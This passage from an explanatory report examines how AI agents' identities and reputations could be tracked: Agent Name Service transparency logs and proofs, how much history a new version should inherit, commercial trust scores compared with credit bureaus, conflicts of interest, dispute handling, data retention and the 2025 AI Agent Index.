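Changing a single character in any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes this as a checkpoint.

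An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry C is there, the operator gives the wholesaler *h*(D) and *h*(AB). The wholesaler hashes entry C, combines the result with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), and combines that with *h*(AB). If the final value matches the signed root, C is in the log. The wholesaler doesn't need to see the florist's entry. The proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries and about 30 for a log of a billion, which is less than a kilobyte.

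A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the wholesaler saved a checkpoint when the log held only A and B, so the root was *h*(AB). The operator now supplies *h*(CD), and the wholesaler checks that the old root and *h*(CD) together produce the new root. If the operator had since rewritten or deleted A, it could not feasibly find a value that makes this calculation work.

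Somebody can use these proofs to catch a dishonest operator only if they saved an earlier checkpoint and compare it with the new one. The operator could also keep two logs, showing the wholesaler one that includes the revocation of version 1.0 and the bakery one that omits it. Both logs would have valid signatures and proofs, so the two companies would discover the trick only by comparing roots. GoDaddy and Hashgraph Online, a group that develops standards for public ledgers, have proposed publishing each root on such a ledger, where everyone could see the same root and when it appeared.

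Publishing roots doesn't help if the registration authority and the log operator collude to enter a false registration, because the entry would be in the log from the start and every proof would succeed. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the draft's protections don't hold against such collusion and that one organisation may run both services. GoDaddy built both in its own implementation.

### True entries and unchanged software

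An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the entry was true when the authority made it. The authority can confirm who controlled a domain on a certain day, but it doesn't test whether version 1.1 bills customers correctly or whether the firm described the upgrade honestly.

The log also can't show whether the agent is running the registered version. The authority can log a hash of the agent's description, but it doesn't inspect the running code. If the packaging firm switches to a cheaper model without registering the change, version 1.0 remains the latest version in the log and all its proofs stay valid. A firm that rents its model from another company may not know the model has changed.

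Courtney and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor that can sign a statement about the code they run, or cryptographic proofs about the computation. Some of ANS's promoters claim more than the April draft supports, since under that draft ANS only records what the operator has declared. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that users would be able to verify whether an agent's code and operational history "remain authentic and unchanged". Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, wrote in an opinion piece for Fortune that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version.

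Old audits can also look current. In the draft's sample data, a customer-support agent registers version 1.5.0 on 5 March 2026. That version's card links to an audit report dated 15 January and valid for a year, but has no field for the version the auditor tested. The earlier date may be harmless here, because this is a SOC 2 report, which covers a company's controls more than any one release. The missing version would matter if the audit had tested what the agent can do.

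### When the agent changes hands

Under ERC-8004, whoever buys an agent's token also gets its ratings. Courtney and colleagues try to detect a change of control instead and require the authority to revoke the old registration when it finds one. It has three ways of finding out:

- The authority repeats the domain check at every renewal and every new version.
- A monitoring service watches the domain registrar's public record for a new owner.
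- The authority notices when a different organisation tries to register a version on a domain that already has an active agent.

Suppose the packaging firm sells the invoicing agent and its domain to a competitor. If the competitor registers a new version under its own name, the authority will notice the mismatch and revoke the firm's registration. If the competitor changes nothing, the authority may not find out until the next renewal. The authority could learn of the sale earlier from the registrar's record, but registrars often hide domain owners' names for privacy.

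If the competitor instead buys all the shares in Harbour Packaging Ltd, none of the three checks will detect the sale, because the same company still owns the domain and has the same LEI. To detect it, someone would have to monitor the records of who owns the company.

Sine describes a harder case, in which a supplier buys the agent that a customer uses to choose between suppliers, keeps its software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. He presents ANS as a way to detect such changes. If the sale changes who controls the domain, ANS might detect the sale. But if the new owner rewrites the agent's instructions, ANS will record that change only if the owner registers it, and an owner who wants to deceive customers has no reason to do so.

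An operator can also leave its history behind without selling anything. Courtney and colleagues suggest that a score provider could collect reputation under an agent's full domain name, but the owner of a domain can create any number of subdomains at no extra cost and register a new agent on each. A score provider can prevent this by grouping agents by the organisation that controls them. If the operator chooses to supply a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the provider can also follow the company across different domains.

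### Separate jobs for registration, logging and scoring

ANS divides the work of a registry maintainer among several services, which different organisations can run.

| Role | What it does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Checks domains, arranges certificates and reports events to the log | Judging the agent's conduct |
| Log operator | Stores signed events and publishes checkpoints and proofs | Checking whether the events are true |
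| Monitor | Compares live DNS records and agent cards with the log | Suspending or revoking an agent |
| Trust Index provider | Combines log entries with outside evidence into a score | Deciding whether to deal with the agent |

This division prevents one careless or hostile monitor from shutting down an honest agent, because the registration authority can't act on a single monitor's report. Once enough monitors report the same mismatch with proof, the authority checks it again and can then suppress the agent, so that directories stop listing it. Suppression can be reversed, unlike revocation.

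The draft's target is to detect changed DNS records within 24 hours, so a thief who redirects the invoicing agent's address in the morning might collect payments all day. The payment agent can protect itself by making its own checks before each large payment. The draft's Bronze check covers only the ordinary website certificate. A Silver check also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in secured DNS records, and a Gold check also checks the log. These labels describe how thoroughly the client has checked, so even a fraudulent agent can pass a Gold check if its registration is in order.

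Trust Index providers score agents on five dimensions: integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. Any organisation can become a provider, and several can score the same agent from the same logs. Courtney and colleagues leave the calculation to a companion specification, but they list some of the evidence it could use. An operator can improve an agent's identity score with an LEI or a certificate that names a verified organisation, and its integrity score by publishing a signed card for the agent, especially one with a receipt from the log. For behavioural reputation, the draft suggests transaction records, settlement rates and dispute flags.

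An operator can therefore improve two of the five dimensions even if its agent never sends a correct invoice. Suppose an agent scores 100 each for identity and integrity, 90 each for solvency and safety, and 40 for behaviour. Its plain average would be 84, above the wholesaler's threshold of 75, so the wholesaler should set a separate minimum for behaviour.

MolTrust, which has its own interest in how agents prove their reputation, objects that relying parties can't check how a trust score was calculated. They check the provider's signature but don't recompute the score. MolTrust quotes the Trust Index specification as allowing two providers to give the same agent different scores. Such differences can be useful, because relying parties worry about different failures. The objection about checking is stronger where a provider uses private transaction records, which the public log doesn't contain.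 Competition between providers won't expose a bad score if nobody can compare the evidence behind it, or if the operators who pay for scores prefer generous ones.

### Six failures in the first 100 tasks

A registry can use the version history to detect when an upgrade makes an agent worse. Suppose the invoicing agent sent 10 bad bills in 1,000 tasks under version 1.0, then 6 in its first 100 tasks under version 1.1. A provider that pools all the records under the agent's domain sees 16 failures in 1,100 tasks, a rate of only 1.5%, compared with 6% for version 1.1 alone.

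The separate rates are 1% and 6%. If version 1.1 still had a true failure rate of 1%, the probability of six or more failures in 100 independent tasks would be:

1 − Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from 0 to 5

This is about 0.05%, or once in roughly 1,900 upgrades. The calculation treats the old rate as exactly 1%, although 10 failures in 1,000 tasks only give an estimate of it. Another way to test the difference is to assume that both versions are equally reliable and that the 16 failures fell at random among the 1,100 tasks. The chance of six or more landing in the last 100 is then still only about 0.2%.

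The pooled rate could cost the wholesaler money. A clerk's check costs €12 and a bad payment can't be recovered, so at a failure rate of 1.5% it is worth checking bills above about €825. At 6%, it is worth checking bills above €200. If the wholesaler relied on the pooled rate when the actual rate was 6%, it would pay an €800 bill unchecked, saving €12 but losing €48 on average.

The failure rate under version 1.1 is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. But a provider could warn relying parties without knowing the precise rate, by issuing a warning when failures in the first 100 tasks reach a fixed number.

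| Failures needed for a warning | Chance of a false warning at an unchanged rate of 1% | Chance of a warning if the rate has risen to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 56% |

A provider that watches thousands of agents will raise some false warnings. Even if it waited for six failures before raising one, 10,000 harmless upgrades would produce about five false warnings, and it would miss almost half of the agents whose failure rate had risen to 6%. For large payments, a warning after three or four failures is probably better, because an unnecessary check costs much less than a bad bill. If the provider tests again after every task, it also has to allow for the extra chances of a false warning.

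The new version may not have caused the failures. Perhaps the firm gave it the customers with complicated refunds first, or one customer complained six times about the same mistake. Because ANS allows two versions to be active at once, the firm could assign incoming jobs to them at random for a few weeks. If version 1.1 then failed much more often, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

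In *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport*, GoDaddy expects behaviour scores to "drop instantly" if an attack causes an agent's success rate to plummet. Clients could then reject the agent before anyone revokes its certificate. But a provider that pools results from all versions would see the invoicing agent's success rate fall only from 99% to 98.5%.

### What a new version should inherit

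ANS makes it possible to follow an agent's history across versions, but the April draft leaves providers to decide how much of that history should count. The Beta method with a uniform prior shows how much that decision matters.

| Treatment of version 1.0's record | Score when 1.1 starts | Score after 100 tasks with 6 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in full | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Count it at one-tenth weight | 0.980 | 0.960 |
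| Ignore it | 0.500 | 0.931 |

If version 1.1 inherits its predecessor's whole record, it can fail for some time before its reputation suffers. An operator could also build an excellent record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. If version 1.1 inherits nothing, a firm that corrects a spelling mistake has to start again with no record. Some firms would delay security fixes, or make them without registering a new version, to protect their score. A dishonest operator could register a new version after every fraud to wipe out the complaints.

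Giving old evidence less weight is a reasonable compromise, but how much less should depend on what changed. ANS version numbers have three parts, which developers usually use to distinguish major changes from small fixes. But the operator chooses the number and could label a new model a small fix. A list of the software's components would be more informative. The draft allows the agent's card to link to one, but in the draft's example the operator wrote the list.

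If version 1.1 fails, the firm can redeploy the code of version 1.0, but ANS requires it to register that code under a new version number. A provider that started a new record for every version would then ignore the 1,000 tasks that this code had already completed. The provider could safely restore the old record if it could verify that the code was identical, but the April draft doesn't allow it to do that.

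A new model and a new owner also affect different parts of the record. A provider could handle them separately, for example in this way:

| Part of the record | New model, same owner | New owner, same software |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's identity | Keep | Verify again |
| Solvency | Keep | Assess again |
| Handling of complaints | Keep | Start again |
| Failure rate | Reduce the weight | Keep, but watch for changes |
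| Safety tests | Repeat | Keep only if the code is verifiably the same |

Records of serious fraud should stay visible in all these cases, with the date of the fraud and the name of the operator at the time. A relying party can then decide whether a new model or owner makes the fraud less relevant.

Even a relying party that trusts the old record can limit what it risks on a new version. The wholesaler could keep letting the invoicing agent bill small amounts but send larger bills to a clerk until version 1.1 has completed a set number of tasks. This is a small burden on an honest firm and gives failures time to appear before much money is at risk.

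### After the expired draft

ANS began in 2025 as a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF never endorsed ANS. The April 2026 version from Courtney and colleagues expired on 15 October.

Development has moved to the Linux Foundation, which welcomed ANS as a project on 10 November. According to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), the specification now has seven documents, covering naming, registration, DNS records, the log, monitoring and authentication between agents. The list doesn't include scoring, so the Trust Index doesn't appear to be part of the core specification.

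The foundation calls the specification formalised, but Agent Name Service's own website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts under active development. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written news summary, gives their version numbers as 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. It also reports that on 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active", and that the project had not adopted the change three days later.

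Some details have already changed. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that the main DNS records now use the format of DNS-AID, a separate project, and that ANS adds one record of its own to point to the log. GoDaddy still has a lot of influence, as its employees hold three of the five seats on the first steering committee. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

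There is little public evidence of how widely ANS is used. Eleven organisations support the project, including Cloudflare, Salesforce and the certificate company DigiCert. The agent directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can now check ANS identities. GoDaddy's Scott Courtney says that ANS has been running in production since November 2025, but the company's announcements don't give the number of registered agents or of clients that check them.

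GoDaddy also took part in a demonstration with Singapore's government in October, along with Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* describes it as a test of how to verify agents' identities during transactions across independent platforms. The article doesn't name ANS or give any results. No published study has measured whether ANS helps relying parties notice that an agent has a worse model or a new owner before they lose money.

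## Commercial trust scores and the credit bureau model

Lenders usually buy a report on a borrower from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories from many lenders, instead of investigating the borrower's whole past themselves. They also buy a score that summarises the report. Some companies want to offer the same service for AI agents. The wholesaler could then buy a single score for the invoicing agent instead of working through its versions, ratings and disputes.

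*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a common format for such scores. It is one of a family of drafts that Chris Hood of Nomotic is writing for AGTP, a protocol for agents. Hood published the first version in May and added the comparison with credit bureaus in June. The IETF's copy of the latest version, dated 30 October, lists one author and no official status, so the IETF hasn't endorsed it. Hood calls it an early working draft in which the scoring method is still a placeholder.

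The draft standardises identifiers, types of evidence, and each score's format, maximum age and signing method. Each score provider chooses its own formula and may keep it secret, because Hood regards the formula as the provider's intellectual property. He recommends publishing a description of the method, including the weights, but doesn't require it. He invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, the three large American credit bureaus, to become providers.

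Experian had already announced its own service in April. The service links each agent to a verified consumer and device, and keeps a registry of scores based on the agents' behaviour and other signs of risk (Experian, 2026). According to Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, businesses can use the scores to approve known good agents and to challenge or block those they can't verify. Experian describes the inputs only in general terms and gives no formula.

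### A signed score from issue to expiry

Suppose a score provider registers and scores the packaging firm's invoicing agent. Under the October version of Hood's draft, the process would work like this:

1. The provider verifies the agent's identity, for example by checking that the firm controls its domain. An agent whose operator merely claims to belong to an organisation gets a lower tier and a warning.
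2. The provider collects evidence, such as signed records of the agent's actions and attestations from others.
3. At 14:30:00 the provider computes a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent without a history should start between 0.40 and 0.60.
4. The provider writes the score and the time into the agent's identity document and signs it. Anyone who changes either one breaks the signature.
5. The payment agent checks the signature, the range of the score, its age, and whether the provider is on the wholesaler's approved list. If any check fails, it must not base its decision on the score.
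6. The payment agent applies the wholesaler's own threshold, which the draft doesn't set.
7. At 14:30:30 the score becomes too old for a payment. It remains recent enough for a simple request for information until 14:30 the next day.

These recommended time limits don't fit together well. Hood recommends that providers refresh the scores of agents that handle payments at least every five minutes. At that minimum rate, a score would be recent enough for a payment during only 30 seconds of every five minutes. The rest of the time, the wholesaler would have to wait, accept an older score, or find a provider that computes scores on request.

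A recent score can also rest on old evidence. If the provider hasn't yet processed the bakery's complaint, it can recompute the same score of 0.81 every 30 seconds and sign it with a new timestamp. The payment agent would need the date of the latest evidence as well, and the draft has no standard field for that.

### What the draft leaves out

Providers that combine several components into one score should publish the components too. In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance (how well its identity is established), 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance, and its overall score is 0.78. The plain average would be 0.825. Weighting behaviour at 52% and the other three components at 16% each would give exactly 0.78, but many other weightings would too, so the wholesaler can't work out how much behaviour counted.

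The behaviour component might also leave out what the wholesaler cares about. Hood's list includes time in service and attempts to exceed the agent's permissions or budget. An invoicing agent that bills the bakery twice may stay within its permissions and budget both times. The bakery's complaint would fit better under "peer reputation", a component that the draft reserves but doesn't define. A provider could add its own component for billing errors, but two providers might define it differently.

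Hood expects each agent to have scores from several providers, but the October version doesn't yet provide a way to deliver them. The authority that registered the agent signs its identity document, and the score has to be inside that document. Hood has postponed a format for separately signed scores, and relying parties must not use scores delivered outside the identity document. A credit bureau that didn't register the invoicing agent therefore has no approved way to send its score to the wholesaler.

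The draft has no procedure for disputing a score either. Hood lists dispute handling among the systems credit bureaus have already built and could extend to agents.

### How often credit reports are wrong

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested the accuracy of credit reports in a study that it sent to Congress in December 2012. In it, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three large bureaus with a study associate's help. The researchers sent reports with possible errors to FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, for rescoring (FTC, 2013). Participants then disputed the possible errors with the bureaus, and the researchers compared the old reports with the new ones.

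| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a different score after the change | 13% |
| Had errors that could lead to worse terms for a loan or insurance | 5% |

The first and last figures come from Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, and the other two from Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy*. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, emphasises the 5%. That is reasonable for a lender, because most errors didn't change anyone's risk category. But among 200 million people with credit files, 5% would be 10 million.

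In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute. Only 37 now accepted the disputed information as correct, according to CBS News' *Some credit report errors never get fixed*. The other 84 may not all have been right, since the follow-up recorded what they believed. The FTC also checked whether negative entries came back after bureaus had removed them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). Removed entries could easily come back in agents' records too. For example, a provider that copies ratings from a blockchain every night could restore a false complaint that it had deleted the day before.

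The study provides much less evidence about errors that make a borrower look better, because participants had little reason to dispute a report that omitted a missed payment. Relying parties lose money through these errors. If the registry is missing four complaints about double billing, the packaging firm won't ask the provider to add them.

A more basic weakness of agent scores is that it can be unclear what they predict. A credit score predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. Lenders later find out whether that happened, so a bureau can check how often people with a given score defaulted. Hood's draft doesn't define what a score of 0.81 predicts. The score could refer to fraud, billing mistakes or exceeded permissions, and a provider that hasn't chosen one can't test whether its scores are accurate.

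### Which legal duties would reach an agent's score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law from 1970, gives people several rights over their credit reports:

- **Access.** Bureaus must show people what is in their files.
- **Accuracy.** Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible.
- **Disputes.** A bureau must investigate a disputed entry free of charge, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete it if it proves wrong or the bureau can't verify it.
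- **Notice.** A lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell them. As the FTC explained to the Senate, the notice must also say that they can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute errors.
- **Age.** Bureaus must generally leave out most negative entries after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. The limits don't apply to some large loans, life insurance policies and well-paid jobs.

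The Act protects individuals. If Harbour Packaging were an American company, it would have none of these rights over a report on its invoicing agent, however badly a false entry damaged its business.

The answer may change if the operator is an individual. The information must also bear on something like the person's creditworthiness, character or general reputation, and someone must use it, or expect to use it, to decide whether the person qualifies for personal credit, insurance, a job or certain other dealings.

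| What the provider scores | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company's invoicing agent | No, because the report is about a company |
| A software product with thousands of users | Probably not, because the score describes none of them |
| A freelancer's agent, for a client offering a business contract | Unclear, because the subject is an individual but the purpose is commercial |
| A consumer's shopping agent, for a shop deciding whether to accept an order | Possibly, depending on what the score reveals about the person and how the shop uses it |

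Experian's service comes closest to the last case because it ties each agent to a verified consumer. If Experian lowers an agent's score after the agent repeatedly orders goods and cancels them, the score reflects the consumer's habits, and a shop that blocks the agent also blocks the consumer. Experian could argue that it only checks for fraud and leaves decisions about the customer to the shop. A court would have to look at what the score contained and how shops used it.

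A score provider could offer everyone the same rights by contract, without waiting for a court. It would then have to investigate disputes from companies too, including large operators that can afford to contest every complaint.

### Who pays for the rating

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They first sold ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies and banks that issue the bonds, which gave them a reason to please the firms whose bonds they rated.

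The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006. Plenty of banks lost their own money by making the same assumptions about house prices, so these failures don't prove that the fees distorted the ratings.

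*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolates the effect of payment better by studying an earlier period, when Moody's and S&P switched to charging bond issuers at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. While S&P still charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that would bring in higher fees or were of lower quality, where S&P had most to gain from a generous rating.

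Rating agencies reply that investors would ignore a rater known for selling good grades, so its ratings would soon lose their value. Covitz and Harrison tested this defence in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2003) by comparing about 2,000 rating changes with earlier movements in bond prices. If agencies had been protecting their best customers, investors should have anticipated those customers' downgrades long before the agencies announced them. Covitz and Harrison did not find this pattern and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more to agencies than pleasing those customers.

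Reputation restrained credit rating agencies least where a few customers brought in a lot of money and nobody could quickly check the ratings. An agency that rates thousands of ordinary companies loses little by offending one of them, and its mistakes come to light regularly. Before 2008, by contrast, a small number of banks produced most of the complicated mortgage securities, and bad ratings took several years to become obvious.

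A provider of agent scores that earns €5,000 a year from each of 2,000 operators can afford to lose any one of them. But if one platform hosts 800 of those operators and pays their fees, the provider risks losing €4 million of its €10 million income by giving the platform's agents bad scores. Charging the parties that rely on the scores would reduce this conflict of interest, but buyers can easily share scores with others who haven't paid, so the provider may not earn enough to investigate anyone properly. Charging for each lookup would solve part of that problem, and making scores expire after 30 seconds would make them hard to resell.

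### SecureAuth's registry

SecureAuth, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, opened its Agent Trust Registry to the public on 29 April 2026. SecureAuth (2026) describes it as a free, "vendor-neutral" directory that evaluates widely used business agents and recommends how to deploy them safely. In May the registry covered 159 agents, including Claude Code, OpenClaw and Salesforce's Agentforce.

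The registry scores products, not individual installations. Its scores may help the wholesaler's security team decide whether to let employees use Claude Code, but the payment agent can't use them to check whether harbour-invoicing-01 sends correct bills, even if the invoicing agent runs on a product in the directory.

SecureAuth's *The Control Layer for Enterprise AI Agents* explains how the registry derives risk levels from an agent's security posture, meaning how well it is protected, and its exposure, meaning how many tools and how much data it can reach:

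| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong posture** | Low risk | Medium risk |
| **Weak posture** | High risk | Very high risk |

Under this scheme, a poorly protected agent that can read only a lunch menu ranks as riskier than a well-protected agent that can move all of a company's money. That ranking may suit a security team deciding what to fix, but it would not suit one that has to limit the worst possible loss. Some of the definitions also depend on how a company has set up the agent. "High risk", for example, assumes enforced limits on what the agent can reach, which only some companies will have.

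SecureAuth links to a longer methodology and says that it bases the scores on its own continuous profiling rather than on vendors' claims about themselves. It also says that the scores are not a recommendation or a certification, and that organisations should do their own evaluation. A company that accepted those terms and relied on a wrong score would probably struggle to recover its losses.

The registry runs on Agentic Authority, which SecureAuth sells to discover agents, control their actions and quarantine those that misbehave. SecureAuth advertises the registry and the product on the same page, and the remedy for a "very high" rating is to apply security controls and reduce access. It also offers companies a free two-week assessment. According to SecureAuth's *The AI agent risk you cannot see*, the assessment ends with a 45-minute presentation that recommends a first control.

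SecureAuth gains when companies worry enough about agents to buy protection, so it has an incentive to give agents scores that are too low. Rating agencies paid by issuers have the opposite incentive, to give grades that are too high. SecureAuth also competes in identity software with Microsoft, which sells its own agents.

None of this shows that SecureAuth has distorted a score. It has more than 500 business customers who could notice exaggerated warnings, and vendors such as Salesforce can publicly contest an unfair rating. Security companies also see attacks that a neutral academic group might never hear about. SecureAuth could test the suspicion by publishing its scores from a year earlier alongside each product's security incidents since then. If products rated "high risk" had no more incidents than those rated "low" with similar numbers of users, customers would know to ignore the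 risk levels.

### Secret or published formulas

Providers have a good argument for keeping their scoring formulas secret. If an operator knows that a score rises after 50 payments with no complaint, it can make 50 payments to itself. Fraud detection depends heavily on attackers not knowing which patterns raise suspicion. A company that has spent years improving its formula also loses that investment if competitors can copy it.

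A secret scoring formula prevents others from finding mistakes. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* instead publishes every input and weight, so that anyone can recompute a score and compare it across registries. This works only if the inputs are public, which rules out confidential invoices. Hashgraph Online still lists HCS-25 as in progress.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is changing the published weights behind its RiskRubric scores for AI services. It is removing reputation, which used to count for 5%, and adding a 16% weight for "excessive agency", which covers whether a service stays within its limits. A service that scores 40 on reputation, 50 on excessive agency and 80 on everything else would see its total fall from 78 to 75.2. Because the weights are public, a customer can see that the drop came from the new weights and that the service didn't get worse.

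Lawmakers and courts have tried to protect scoring formulas while giving people an explanation of their scores. American bureaus can keep their formulas secret, but they must tell people who request their credit score the main factors that lowered it, usually up to four. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person has a right to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to produce a score. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority decides how much it must disclose.

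Providers could also publish evidence of accuracy without revealing anything about the formula. A provider might report that 0.4% of invoices from agents with scores between 80 and 85 were bad. The wholesaler, whose limit for a €4,800 bill is 0.25%, could then send the bill to a clerk. Most relying parties would find this figure more useful than the formula, provided an outside auditor had checked it.

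### One provider or several

With a single provider, scores would be comparable and an operator would have to correct a mistake only once. But a false entry could shut the operator out of the whole market, and the provider would have little reason to fix it quickly. With several providers, the wholesaler can notice when one score differs sharply from the rest. Agent Name Service takes this approach by letting several Trust Index providers score the same agent.

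Competition can also make scores worse if operators choose who rates them. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency that challenged Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

Operators can benefit from competition between score providers even when every provider is honest. Suppose an agent's accurate score is 75 and each provider's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. An operator that gets one score can expect 75. If it buys three independent scores and shows only the highest, it can expect 80, and with nine, 83. The wholesaler can prevent this by choosing the provider itself or by asking for every score the agent has received.

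### When an entry is false

A false entry can harm a company, as in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1985. Dun & Bradstreet, a bureau that reports on businesses, told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a construction firm in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student whom the bureau paid to read court papers had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy filing for the firm's, and nobody checked with the firm.

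Greenmoss learned of the report only because its bank mentioned it. The bureau sent a correction about a week later but refused to name the five subscribers, so Greenmoss couldn't reassure them directly. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the award.

If a relying party's software silently rejects a packaging firm's invoicing agent because of a false score, the firm may only notice that it has fewer customers. The software could send a notice with every rejection, naming the score's provider, the date of the score and the main reasons. However, a fraudster would get the same notice and could use it to find out what to change. A provider could reduce this risk by showing operators the complaints against them but not the rules it uses to detect fake reviews.

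Operators also need a faster appeal than consumers have. If a provider recalculates scores every five minutes and takes 30 days to investigate a dispute, it will use the disputed entry 8,640 times before deciding. It could mark the entry as disputed at once and publish the score with and without it. If it removed every disputed entry, dishonest operators would dispute every complaint against them.

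Providers decide how much to check entries and save money by checking less, which is a reason to make them pay for false ones. But if a provider could lose a lawsuit over any complaint it stored, it would probably delete the bakery's rating as soon as the packaging firm's lawyer wrote a letter. The agent's record would then look better than it should, and future customers would not see the warning. The bakery might also stay silent to avoid being sued itself.

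American law compromises on this for reports about individuals. People can generally sue bureaus, and those who supply them with information, for defamation over a report only if they acted with malice or wilful intent to injure. In return, bureaus must meet the duties in the Act and owe damages if they don't, including $100 to $1,000 per consumer for wilful violations, even without proof of financial loss. A similar rule for agents could protect providers that investigate disputes promptly and clients who complain honestly, while leaving others open to lawsuits.

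### Clients' data

To verify that an invoicing agent billed a bakery twice, a trust score provider would want to see both invoices. Those invoices also reveal what the bakery buys, how much it pays and perhaps who its customers are. Clients may refuse to contribute to a registry that collects such details, and a provider that stores millions of invoices becomes an attractive target for thieves.

In its free assessments, SecureAuth stores which person used which agent, the tools the agent called, whether they worked, and the names and sizes of files it accessed. It never collects prompts, file contents or the agent's answers, and it deletes the raw data within three months. These limits protect customers well, but a score based on this data couldn't reflect whether an invoice was correct.

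A provider that needs to check the contents of disputed invoices could have a trusted auditor inspect them and store only the result, such as "double billing confirmed". Clients would then have to trust the auditor rather than the whole registry. The operator must still learn enough to answer the complaint. If a packaging firm has double-billed only one bakery, it will know who complained even if the provider hides the name.

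### How long to keep a bad record

If a registry deletes old records, an operator can wait until the record of its fraud is gone. Deletion would also remove the evidence needed to test old scores, and it would not work with a transparency log, which has to keep every entry.

But a record of an old failure can mislead. If it is kept for seven years, a limit designed for people, it could outlast dozens of versions of an agent. A record about a person can also follow them long after they've changed. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when it is no longer needed for its original purpose. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that the German credit bureau SCHUFA couldn't keep information about people's release from debt longer than the public insolvency register, which deleted it after six months.

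Companies don't have this right, but a one-person business can be hard to separate from its owner. If a freelancer runs an agent under their own name, the agent's ratings may be personal data. Putting those ratings on a public blockchain creates a serious problem, because neither the freelancer nor the client can delete them.

A registry can avoid part of this conflict by keeping names and details in an ordinary database and putting only a hash in the permanent log. It should mix a random secret value into each hash, since an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry such as "Harbour Packaging, billed twice", hash it and compare the results. When the maintainer deletes the details and the secret value, the log's proofs still work, but nobody can feasibly recover the entry from the hash. European regulators may still treat some of what remains as personal data, so this method doesn't guarantee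 that a registry complies with the law.

Different records also need different time limits. A registry might drop minor billing complaints a year after the operator replaces the software, but keep a confirmed fraud on the operator's record for seven years. That way, a freelancer whose agent once sent a wrong invoice wouldn't have to explain it for the rest of their career.

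## Records kept by researchers, non-profits and governments

Researchers, non-profits and public authorities that keep records about AI agents don't usually sell ratings to the companies they describe, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that commercial score providers face. But they depend on what those companies publish or must report by law.

### The AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of conditions:

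- **Agency.** The agent can work with little supervision, pursue a goal through several steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded tasks. It has to meet all four conditions.
- **Impact.** Many people search for the agent, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry groups or safety commitments. One of these is enough.
- **Practicality.** The public can use the agent for general purposes without software engineering skills.

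The result is 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms where businesses build their own agents. The last set of conditions excludes specialised agents, such as the packaging firm's invoicing agent, and agents that companies use only internally.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each handled certain categories of field for every agent, which made the entries more consistent than if each had taken a few agents. A second person reviewed every entry, and the researchers settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% of the companies replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the agents.

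| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A published safety document about the agent itself | 4 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
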